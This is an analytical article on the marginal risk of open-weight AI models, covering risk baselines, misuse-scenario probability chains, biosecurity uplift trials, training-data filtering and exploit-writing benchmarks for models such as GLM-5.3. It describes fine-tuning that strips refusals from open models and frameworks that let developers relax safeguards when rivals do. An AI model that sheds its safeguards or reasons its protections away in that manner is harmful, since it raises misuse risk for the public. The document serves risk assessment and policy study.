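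Duplicate models create a different problem. If two developers publish equally dangerous models on the same day, each can argue that its own model adds almost no marginal risk because attackers would have used the other one, even though the two releases together caused all the harm. Meta's framework allows this argument, because it counts a model as critical only if the threat would not occur without that model. Williams and colleagues compare the problem to a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without it, but courts in some places would hold every mine liable.

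*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks the concept of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It gives the example of a laboratory with poor security that has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, and objects to the idea that this laboratory need only consider how much risk it adds. If a second laboratory carries the same independent risk, the chance that at least one of them causes a pandemic is 1.99% a month. Closing the first would lower that chance by 0.99 percentage points, almost the full 1%. The second laboratory's existence therefore hardly excuses the first, so the calculation supports the post's worry about the laboratory more than its attack on the concept.

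Marginal risk can be misleading when the individual risks are very high. A reply to the post gives the example of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. Together they have a 99.2% chance of causing at least one, but the third adds only 3.2 percentage points to the 96% that the other two create. The third developer could call its contribution small despite being 80% likely to cause a disaster. The marginal figure is correct, but it would be absurd to use it as the only standard.

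Whether a rival's dangerous model reduces a developer's own marginal risk depends on the kind of harm. A criminal who already has one good model gains little from a second, but each model can cause its own accidents. Williams and colleagues note that bad health advice, for example, will probably become more common as more people are exposed to careless models. Even for misuse, they argue that another risky model adds no risk only if bad actors know about the first one, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. They doubt that the first two conditions always hold and think the third is unlikely to, because models with different strengths can do more in combination.

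Open releases can also affect the safeguards on closed models. In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from Anthropic would be "small". OpenAI had a similar clause, but promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer. An unsafe open model could therefore lead a closed-model developer with far more users to relax its safeguards. The expected harm of the open release should include this effect, though it would be very hard to predict.

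### Total limits, fixed baselines and policies

A regulator could respond to this accumulation by limiting total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries do this. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. UK nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An airline can't relax its standards because a competitor has had more crashes. In the example above, the fifth release would have broken a 25% limit on the total rise in risk.

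Such a limit requires a trustworthy estimate of total risk, which nobody has for AI. Koessler and colleagues also worry that strict limits would encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, levels of measured ability that trigger extra safety measures. The limit is also hard to share out among developers. The fifth developer in the example adds no more risk, in percentage terms, than the first four did, but is the only one the rule stops. If those four were foreign companies outside the regulator's reach, the rule would reward them for publishing early.

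Keeping the baseline fixed is much easier. If every developer had to compare its model with the technology of 2023, the tenth would report a 63% increase in risk, and the trend would be obvious. But this method gives little guidance about whether to release the tenth model. The other nine would already have raised the risk by 55%, and withholding the tenth would not reverse that. A harmless model might fail the test because of the risk that earlier models had added.

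Developers could avoid this by reporting both the increase in risk since a fixed date and the increase over what is already available. A government can use the first figure to see whether the series needs attention, and the second helps with the decision about one model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the less demanding recommendation that developers state which baseline they are using. It also urges them to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

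Governments can also judge a policy instead of a single release. A policy of publishing any model that adds no more than 5% to the total risk allows an increase of 63% when applied ten times. The proper comparison is with the results of a different policy over several years. Suppose that a government has authority over three of the ten developers and stops all three. The total then rises by 41% instead of 63%, a much larger difference than the 5% added by any one release. But if developers abroad publish equally capable models in place of the missing three, stopping them does not reduce the total.

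Judging the policy relies on forecasts about other developers, as every baseline does, but it at least makes them explicit. For a rule that will apply to many models, it is the best of these methods, with a fixed baseline as a check on whether the forecasts were right.

### Measuring the open-closed gap

Much of the argument about baselines depends on how soon open models match closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open models lag by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

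AISI gives open and closed models the same tasks, finds a leading closed model that performed about as well as the open one, and counts the months between their release dates. One set of 70 short tasks tests particular skills, from the level of someone with a technical background but little security experience to that of an expert with more than ten years of it. AISI also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One range has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

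| Open model | Short tasks | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The gap is larger on the network attacks, but AISI considers that evidence weaker because it has fewer of these tests. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, and the results do not show whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. However, AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

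Estimates of closed models' lead in general ability vary more. Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year, based partly on an index of 39 benchmarks, while *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives 6 to 12 months. Both rely on data from 2025 or earlier. A 2026 report from Hugging Face put the lead at 2 to 5 months. A general figure is a poor substitute for measuring the skill in question. Kimi K3, for example, compared much better with its rivals in Moonshot's general tests than in government tests of hacking.

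A gap in months can also misrepresent the difference in ability. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a model from February on the short tasks, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made large jumps between those dates. Open models were therefore only four months behind but may have been far behind in ability. AISI says that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

The figure also omits cost. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. A criminal who can afford only a few attempts with Opus 4.5 could make dozens with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An open model that only matches an older closed one could therefore still add risk by allowing more attempts.

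### What a short gap implies

Supporters of release can argue from a short gap that withholding a model achieves little, since an equally capable one will soon be public anyway. In rough terms,

harm avoided by withholding = extra harm per year × years until someone publishes an equivalent

If releasing a model would cause $12 million of extra harm a year and a rival will publish an equivalent in six months, withholding it avoids $6 million of harm. If the rival needs only two months, withholding it avoids $2 million. Some benefits of release shrink in the same way, because users also have a shorter wait for the rival's model.

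The open-closed gap is the right measure of this delay only for a company at the closed frontier. If Anthropic published its best model, the public would get that level of hacking ability roughly four to seven months early, by AISI's estimate. For Moonshot or Zhipu, the relevant delay is how long another open developer would take to match them. AISI did not measure that, and it may be weeks. The argument also fails as a general policy, because if each developer publishes on the expectation that the others will, they will all publish, even though each might have held back if it had expected the others to hold back.

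Critics argue that a short gap between closed and open models leaves defenders little "preparation time", AISI's term for the period when they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. A company that takes five months to update its systems could manage with a gap of ten months, but would have only one month to spare with a gap of six. A shrinking gap therefore strengthens the critics' case for early testing, though their case for restricting one country's developers is weaker if developers elsewhere are only a few months behind.

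Supporters sometimes treat a short gap between open and closed models as proof that open models add little to what closed models already make possible, but this follows only if criminals can actually use the closed models. When a closed model's safeguards work well, most criminals can't yet use its abilities, so the proper baseline is the best earlier open model. An open release that nearly matches the closed frontier could then be a large step up for them. So the more effective someone thinks closed models' safeguards are, the more they should worry about such a release.

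### How frameworks and evaluators use the idea in 2026

Bengio and colleagues present marginal risk as one approach for policymakers, without recommending it. They consider it difficult to apply in practice because a model's effect on later harm depends so much on the circumstances in which people use it.

Tse and colleagues give marginal risk a larger role in their 2026 framework. This matters because Zhipu, which helped write the framework, publishes open models itself. The framework bases the amount of scrutiny on how a model compares with the most capable closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that equals them needs standard evaluations, and one well below them needs only simplified checks and self-regulation. Tse and colleagues would measure a model's ability after a skilled team had altered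 it.

This directs attention efficiently, but the baseline will rise if closed models keep improving. An open model that is "well below" the closed frontier in 2028 could be more dangerous than the best closed model of 2026 and still qualify for the simplified checks. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this with "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. They want developers to suspend any release that crosses one, and to review periodically whether cumulative trends call for a different threshold. This protection depends on whether developers apply the red lines to models that seem unremarkable compared with their rivals.

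Most evaluations still lack the systematic comparison with a baseline that Tse and colleagues want, and even the better ones cover only part of marginal risk. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with several other models, and AISI did the same for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but both measured only what models can do. Neither estimated how many people would attempt an attack, what defences they would meet or how much damage they would cause. This evidence is hard to collect for open models because, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* explains, nobody can observe most of their use.

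Evaluators could improve the comparison without waiting for such data. They could give the same tasks to separate groups using web search alone, the best older open model, a closed model with its safeguards on, or an altered version of the new model. The results still wouldn't measure expected harm, but they would replace the invented success rates in the fraud example with measured ones, and readers could choose the baseline that fits their decision.

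## What a hypothetical misuse scenario can show

A misuse scenario describes steps by which someone could use a model to cause harm. Critics of open release often argue from scenarios because the catastrophes that worry them most have never happened, so there are no cases to count. These scenarios are speculative, and supporters often dismiss them for that reason. But security specialists routinely write them, and a good one is useful even to a reader who thinks the attack will never happen.

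A coherent scenario shows only that a path to harm exists, but that is enough to rebut the claim that a model could not possibly contribute. Writing out the steps also helps testers identify the hardest one, so they know what to measure. If a fraud depends on a convincing phone call, they should focus on how well the model imitates a voice. Defenders can search the same steps for one that is easy to block. For example, a bank cannot stop the call, but it can hold large transfers for a day.

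The author also has to describe the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes six attributes for this: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A step that is too hard for a student working alone for a weekend may be routine for a funded team with a year to work on it.

A scenario alone does not show how likely the harm is. A novelist can describe a bank robbery in forty consistent steps without knowing how often robbers try it or how often they succeed. Each added step is one more thing that has to go right, although detail tends to make a story feel more likely. Showing that one scenario is far-fetched does not show that the harm is unlikely, because there may be other routes to it. If 20 independent routes each have a 1% chance of succeeding over a decade, the chance that at least one succeeds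 is about 18%.

### A chain of five steps

Suppose that a group needs to complete five steps, A to E, and that success at one step has no bearing on success at the others. With invented chances for a group that has no AI model, the chance of completing all five is

P = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.0108

or about 1.1%. The table shows what would happen if a model helped with only one step but made that step certain to succeed.

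| Step | Chance without a model | Overall chance if the model makes this step certain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1.2% |
| B | 60% | 1.8% |
| C | 50% | 2.2% |
| D | 80% | 1.4% |
| E | 5% | 21.6% |

Perfect help with step A barely raises the group's chance of success, because the group would nearly always complete that step anyway. Perfect help with step E makes success 20 times as likely, because without help the group fails at E 19 times out of 20. For the same reason, even a model that made A, B, C and D all certain would raise the overall chance only to 5%. Readers therefore learn little about the danger from a long account of how a model helps with the easy steps.

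Defenders have more freedom than attackers in such a scenario. Halving the chance that an attacker completes any one step, easy or hard, halves the attacker's overall chance of success, so defenders can choose whichever step is easiest to obstruct.

Because the calculation multiplies five estimates, it also multiplies their errors. If each step is estimated to be twice as likely as it is, the final figure is 32 times too high. This kind of calculation is useful for finding out which estimate matters most, but its final figure is unreliable.

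### Linked steps and repeated attempts

Multiplying the five chances is correct only if the steps are independent, and in practice they rarely are. People who are good at one technical task tend to be good at others. If everyone who can do step C can also do step B, the chance of managing both is 50%, not the 30% that multiplication gives, and the overall chance rises from 1.1% to 1.8%. The correct formula uses the chance of each step among groups that have already completed the earlier ones:

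P = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) × …

Links between steps can also make success less likely. A group that spends money on step B has less for step D, and a clumsy attempt at step C may alert the police before the group reaches step E.

A model can also link the steps by helping a little with several of them. If it raised the chances of B, C and E by a fifth each, the overall chance would rise by 73%, even though its help with any one step would look small in a test.

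Repeated attempts change the result even more. A group that fails at step E may be able to try that step again without starting over. With ten independent tries, its chance at E rises from 5% to 40%, and its overall chance from 1.1% to 8.7%. This is too pessimistic if the group lacks some essential skill, since it will then fail all ten times for the same reason. Different groups may also try separately. If 50 of them each have a 1.08% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

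1 − (1 − 0.0108)⁵⁰ ≈ 42%

The risk of misuse depends as much on the number of attempts as on the difficulty of each, and a scenario rarely contains evidence of how many attempts to expect. Scott Alexander noted that there have been few attempts at bioterrorism, but forecasters have to allow for the possibility that AI will change that.

Open weights matter for retries in particular, because nobody can ban a user who keeps putting suspicious questions to a downloaded model.

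### The first biology studies

Researchers have tested scenarios about biological weapons more thoroughly than most others, partly because the possible damage is so large. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues at MIT (2023) held a hackathon at which participants tried to learn how to obtain and release a dangerous virus. They questioned Meta's original release of the open model Llama 2 and a version the researchers had fine-tuned to remove its refusals. The original usually refused, but the researchers judged that the altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information. They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire such agents. The study did not compare the models with the web as a source of this information.

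Gopal and colleagues' design supports one of these claims well, because comparing the two versions showed that fine-tuning could get past a released model's refusals. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay on the evidence linking open models to bioterrorism, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn criticised the lack of a comparison group. Gopal and colleagues were mainly worried about later models, so a comparison group in 2023 would not have settled their forecast, but it would have shown how far the models of the time were from fulfilling it.

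In a 2024 study at RAND, an American research institute, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using one of two language models. Graders found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Compared with the internet-only teams, those using one model did slightly worse and those using the other did slightly better. But the models had their ordinary safeguards, and some teams struggled with refusals, a problem that someone with an altered open model would not have.

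OpenAI avoided refusals by giving participants a research version of GPT-4 that would answer. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and compared people who had the model with people who had only the internet. On a ten-point scale, the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the experts' was larger. A scenario in which AI turns a complete beginner into a weapons maker may therefore leave out the more plausible user, someone who already has expertise.

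### Newer trials, at computers and in a laboratory

Both 2024 studies graded written work. A person can write a good plan and still fail to carry it out, so later researchers separated what people can do at a computer from what they can do with their hands.

AI has helped novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The largest gain was on a design task, where people with models scored 78% on average and people without them scored 17%. On one long written test, the group without models scored slightly higher, 58% to 53%. People often quote the overall result as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures) and somewhat overstates the gain in accuracy.

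Experts have also done better with a model's help. In Anthropic's 2026 trial of its closed model Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates who planned a catastrophic scenario scored an average of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

Laboratory trials are much rarer. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2025 had only ten participants. Hong and colleagues ran a larger trial that summer with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Each worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with the companies' misuse filters switched off. The scientists who judged the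 results did not know which group each sample came from.

Participants had to complete three core tasks, which together stand in for the laboratory part of making a virus. The success rates for each task come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
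| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| The three rates multiplied | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| People who completed all three | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Multiplying the success rates for each task predicts about one or two successes in each group, but four people with models and five without completed the set. Some participants were probably better at every task, which multiplying the rates ignores. Participants also had to pass the first task before attempting the third, so the third rate already includes the difficulty of the first, and multiplying the two counts it twice. A product built from guesses about terrorists deserves little trust if one built from measured rates in a controlled trial can be off by a factor of five.

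### What a null result shows

A null result is a finding of no statistically significant difference between groups. How much it shows depends partly on the size of the study.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, so they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would be a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

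The researchers then pooled the data from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are strong evidence against a tenfold effect, but are consistent with a modest benefit, no effect, or a small hindrance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main label for such studies because the word implies an improvement that may not exist.

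People who had the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they completed the first core task about six days sooner. This matters if an attacker has more than eight weeks, since someone who is further along after eight weeks may eventually finish.

The participants' lack of experience also limits what the result can show. None had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and they had four hours of training in using language models. Two in five of those with models never uploaded a picture to one, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at the first core task. A trained biologist would ask better questions and notice more of the wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also finds that the benefit may depend on how much the user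 already knows. No published trial has compared experts with and without AI in a laboratory. This is a serious gap because experts may be the first people AI helps to do something dangerous.

The models' age may now be the biggest limitation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examines the participants' chat logs and notebooks for the second core task, which began with planning at a computer and ended with work by hand. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as getting the planning right, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and that the models had often given wrong advice. Under the earlier count, the manual work had looked like the main obstacle, because only 12 people completed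 the task.

Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had a workable plan, so the manual part was easier and the planning harder than they appeared from the original figures. If a better model had given a workable plan to all 60 people who got that far, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, or 32% of the model group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been better with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope much better with poorly worded questions.

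Open models have also become more capable than the closed models used in the trial. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates that open model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after the trial ended. The trial's result therefore no longer describes the best model that people can download, though a model's general ability doesn't show how much better novices would do in a laboratory with it.

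### How each side reads the laboratory trial

People who favour release can point out that the trial did not confirm the danger that earlier benchmark scores had suggested. According to a post from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet novices who could use it were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those who could not. The post's author, who helped to run the trial, says the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters consulted and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. On this reading, the need for manual skill protects the public, and question-and-answer tests cannot measure that protection.

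*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on that protection. The three write for SecureBio and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. In their view, misuse may require only basic laboratory skills, so relying on inexperience is a weak security strategy. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI completed the first core task, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But far fewer completed the second and third, so inexperience was still a considerable barrier over eight weeks.

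The reassuring reading is better for mid-2025 models and untrained users, because a very large effect would probably have shown up. It is much less convincing for a model planned for release in December 2026. The cautious reading also has a gap, because difficulties in the manual work that the trial did not reveal might limit the benefit of better planning advice. The researchers also gave participants their materials and laboratory, whereas a terrorist would have to get both without being noticed.

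Repeating the trial with current models would do more to settle this than further argument about the old data. The original trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and most of that is a fixed cost, so adding another model is fairly cheap. Time is the larger problem, since companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The post proposes trials about twice a year, with ordinary benchmarks in between, but only for releases that a company can largely reverse. The developer of an open model would need the result before publishing the weights. It could offer the model through a monitored service in the meantime, which would delay the open release by a few months.

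A bigger sample would help too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of an unreleased model in which 527 teams of non-specialists worked on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear problems. The researchers divided the teams among four subjects and three groups, with an average of about 44 teams per combination, so questions about one subject still depend on fairly small comparisons.

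### Testing the worst case before release

A trial with an unaltered model cannot show what people could retrain it to do. OpenAI addressed this in its tests of gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as good as they could make it at dangerous biology and hacking, then compared the result with closed models and other open ones.

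The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for "High" risk in both areas. OpenAI concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones, but allowed that it might add slightly to biological capabilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* summarises this as a finding that the release could add new biological capabilities, which is true but leaves out how small OpenAI thought the addition was. Supporters of open release can cite the test as a case of a company checking properly and finding little added danger, though critics can reply that OpenAI set the threshold, ran the test and made the decision.

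The tests measured only what the model could do, but the laboratory trial gives a hint of what people might achieve with it, because o3 was one of the models its participants used. If novices got no large benefit from o3 and several rival models, a weaker open model is unlikely to have given them one. This inference does not cover experts, and it assumes that OpenAI's fine-tuning came close to the best anyone could do. Attackers also have years to improve on that fine-tuning, using methods and data that did not exist in 2025.

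The newest comparable evidence concerns Beam, an open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares it with 12 other open models on tests that include these four:

| Subject of the test | Beam | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% |
| Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 14% |
| Practical virology | 52% | 21.1% |
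| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% | 31% |

The expert scores are rough reference points, because the experts answered only questions in their own fields on some of the tests. All 13 models scored higher than the experts on the pathogen test, and Beam had the highest score by less than a point. Reflection AI says that such scores do not show whether a model improves anyone's work in a laboratory.

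It also ran a small trial, with ten people using Beam and ten using the open model Kimi K3, and concluded that Beam gave no material uplift. The trial involved no laboratory work. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 suits a question about marginal risk, because attackers can already download Kimi K3. But because there was no group without AI, the trial cannot show how much either model helps, so it is no evidence that either is safe. With ten people in each group, one unusual participant can shift an average considerably, and this trial had such an outlier. Its null result is therefore weak evidence that the two models are equally safe.

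Refusal tests are even narrower. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, but did not check whether the answers were accurate. Anyone writing a scenario about a skilled attacker with an open model should assume the attacker has removed the refusals, and focus on whether the model's help is any good.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

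Developers of closed models can respond to inconclusive test results by adding safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several did so in 2025, after they could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Developers of open models need a protection that still works after users download and fine-tune the model. The most promising candidate is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot says it did for hacking.

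For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats but did as well as the others on other subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, about as much as a few thousand books. The filtered models resisted this further training more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods that developers apply after the initial training.

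This is good evidence that a safeguard can be part of the weights, at least in small models. However, when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. In the five-step chain, filtering takes away the model's help for an attacker who does not know what to look for, but it does less against one who can find the right papers and give them to the model.

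Results elsewhere are mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that the effects of filtering seem to last when developers remove a whole field of science, but not when they remove a niche topic or try to prevent a general tendency such as rudeness. The filtering that OpenAI's researchers examined for gpt-oss was ineffective. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, so computing needs are a poor reason not to try filtering, but the filter also removed many harmless documents. Nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters, and Beam has more than 70 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

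Removing a whole field also removes some of the benefit of release. A university that wants an open model for vaccine research may find that the developer left out the virology it needs. The problem is worse in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders rely on much the same knowledge.

Few developers say enough about their data for outsiders to judge what they have left out. Reflection AI describes filtering Beam's data for personal information and sexual content, and says future filtering will target individual harms. Beam's scores on the biology tests are about what one would expect from a model trained on the literature. A developer that does filter out a dangerous subject should test the filtering as an attacker would, by fine-tuning the model on the missing material, giving it a search tool, and measuring how much of the ability comes back.

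## Whether open models help attackers more than defenders

People who repair software and people who attack it both start by looking for vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could use. An exploit is code that takes advantage of one. An open-weight model that is good at finding vulnerabilities can help both sides. The signatories of the July letter expect wide access to help defenders, while Dario Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has been an unusually well-tested example in this dispute since August 2026.

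### How each side could gain more

Defenders greatly outnumber attackers, and they own the systems under attack. A software company, for example, can scan a program before any outsider has a copy. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate abilities, and that an attacker needs both. Defenders need less from the model because they can often fix a vulnerability without writing an exploit. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities but bad at exploiting them should therefore help defenders more than attackers.

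Attackers, however, need only one vulnerability that the defenders missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program has 100 vulnerabilities and that attackers have a 5% chance of finding any given one. If defenders have already repaired a share d of them, the chance that attackers find at least one that still works is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.05 × (1 − d))¹⁰⁰

| Share repaired first | Chance that attackers find one that works |
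|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 5% |

Repairing nearly all of a program's vulnerabilities protects it well, but repairing half barely helps. The formula assumes that attackers and defenders search independently. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same vulnerabilities, which helps defenders who search first. But attackers may find others by fine-tuning the model or spending more on the search.

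Timing can favour attackers too. A published repair shows them where the fault was, and from that moment

exposure = time until users install the repair − time until attackers have an exploit

or zero if users are faster. Suppose that attackers used to need 30 days and users installed repairs within 20, so nobody was exposed. If a model cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the users' time to 10, users are exposed for 8 days, even though they now install repairs twice as fast. Attackers can speed up their part of the work by buying computing power. Users may have to test an update, schedule it and restart their machines, and a model does little to hurry them.

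Defenders gain more only if the people responsible for most exposed software use these models before attackers do and their repairs reach users quickly. Attackers gain more if enough of them can run the model, if it does work they could not previously do or afford, and if repairs stay slow. Defenders can also use closed models, so an argument for publishing the weights also depends on defenders getting something from the weights that a closed service would not give them.

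### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Zhipu had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but the company's description, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's cyber ability developed faster than expected. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

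Zhipu presented the release as a benefit to defenders, saying that an open world "must also have an open shield". It also acknowledged that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public.

The partners had two weeks to look for faults in their own products, but much less time to repair those faults and get the repairs to customers. Any refusals Zhipu strengthened during the delay would protect only against people who did not remove them.

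The delay also held back less than it might seem to, because GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and all its gains come from further training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so a well-funded team could have tried to produce similar gains. Less skilled attackers had to wait for Zhipu to release GLM-5.3. KIberblick puts the minimum for running it at 217 gigabytes, which requires a large machine, but attackers can rent one.

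### Tests of writing exploits

Most of the evidence about GLM-5.3 comes from ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The model submits an exploit, and the test software runs it and awards up to 16 points for what the exploit achieves.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute published a separate test on 30 October, covered in detail by 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The table gives both agencies' scores as percentages of the maximum, with CAISI's earlier results for other models.

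| Model | CAISI | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open) | About 61%, best of three tries | 52% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38% | 33% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21% | 21% |

CAISI's figures do not prove that GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos Preview, because taking the best of three tries raises a score, but the improvement over GLM-5.2 is clear. Zhipu had reported 54% for GLM-5.3 and 24% for GLM-5.2, and the Japanese institute largely confirmed its claim when it repeated the test. Anthropic's newest models were still ahead. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Zhipu's comparison figure for Mythos 5 was 78%.

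The Japanese institute's first run nearly led it to the opposite conclusion. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute checked the logs and found that the model had never submitted anything for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the testers corrected three settings in the software that passed tasks and results to the model, its average rose to 8.34. They could not say which setting mattered most. Attackers can adjust their own settings for as long as they like, so a low score on an open model can be falsely reassuring and needs this kind of checking before anyone relies on it.

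In the corrected run, GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level in eight tasks, meaning the exploit took control of what the program did next. Opus 4.8 reached that level in one task and GLM-5.2 in none. Running all 41 tasks cost about $679 at advertised prices, or roughly $17 each.

The institute notes that V8 was running by itself, without the other protections of a real browser, so taking control of it would not be enough to take over someone's computer. It also notes that the vulnerabilities were already public, and that the model may have seen explanations of them, or exploits, during training. The test therefore does not show that GLM-5.3 can find and exploit an unknown vulnerability.

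*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview produced 56. If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference of six could easily be due to chance. On this measure, an open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview within five months of its announcement. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had declined to predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

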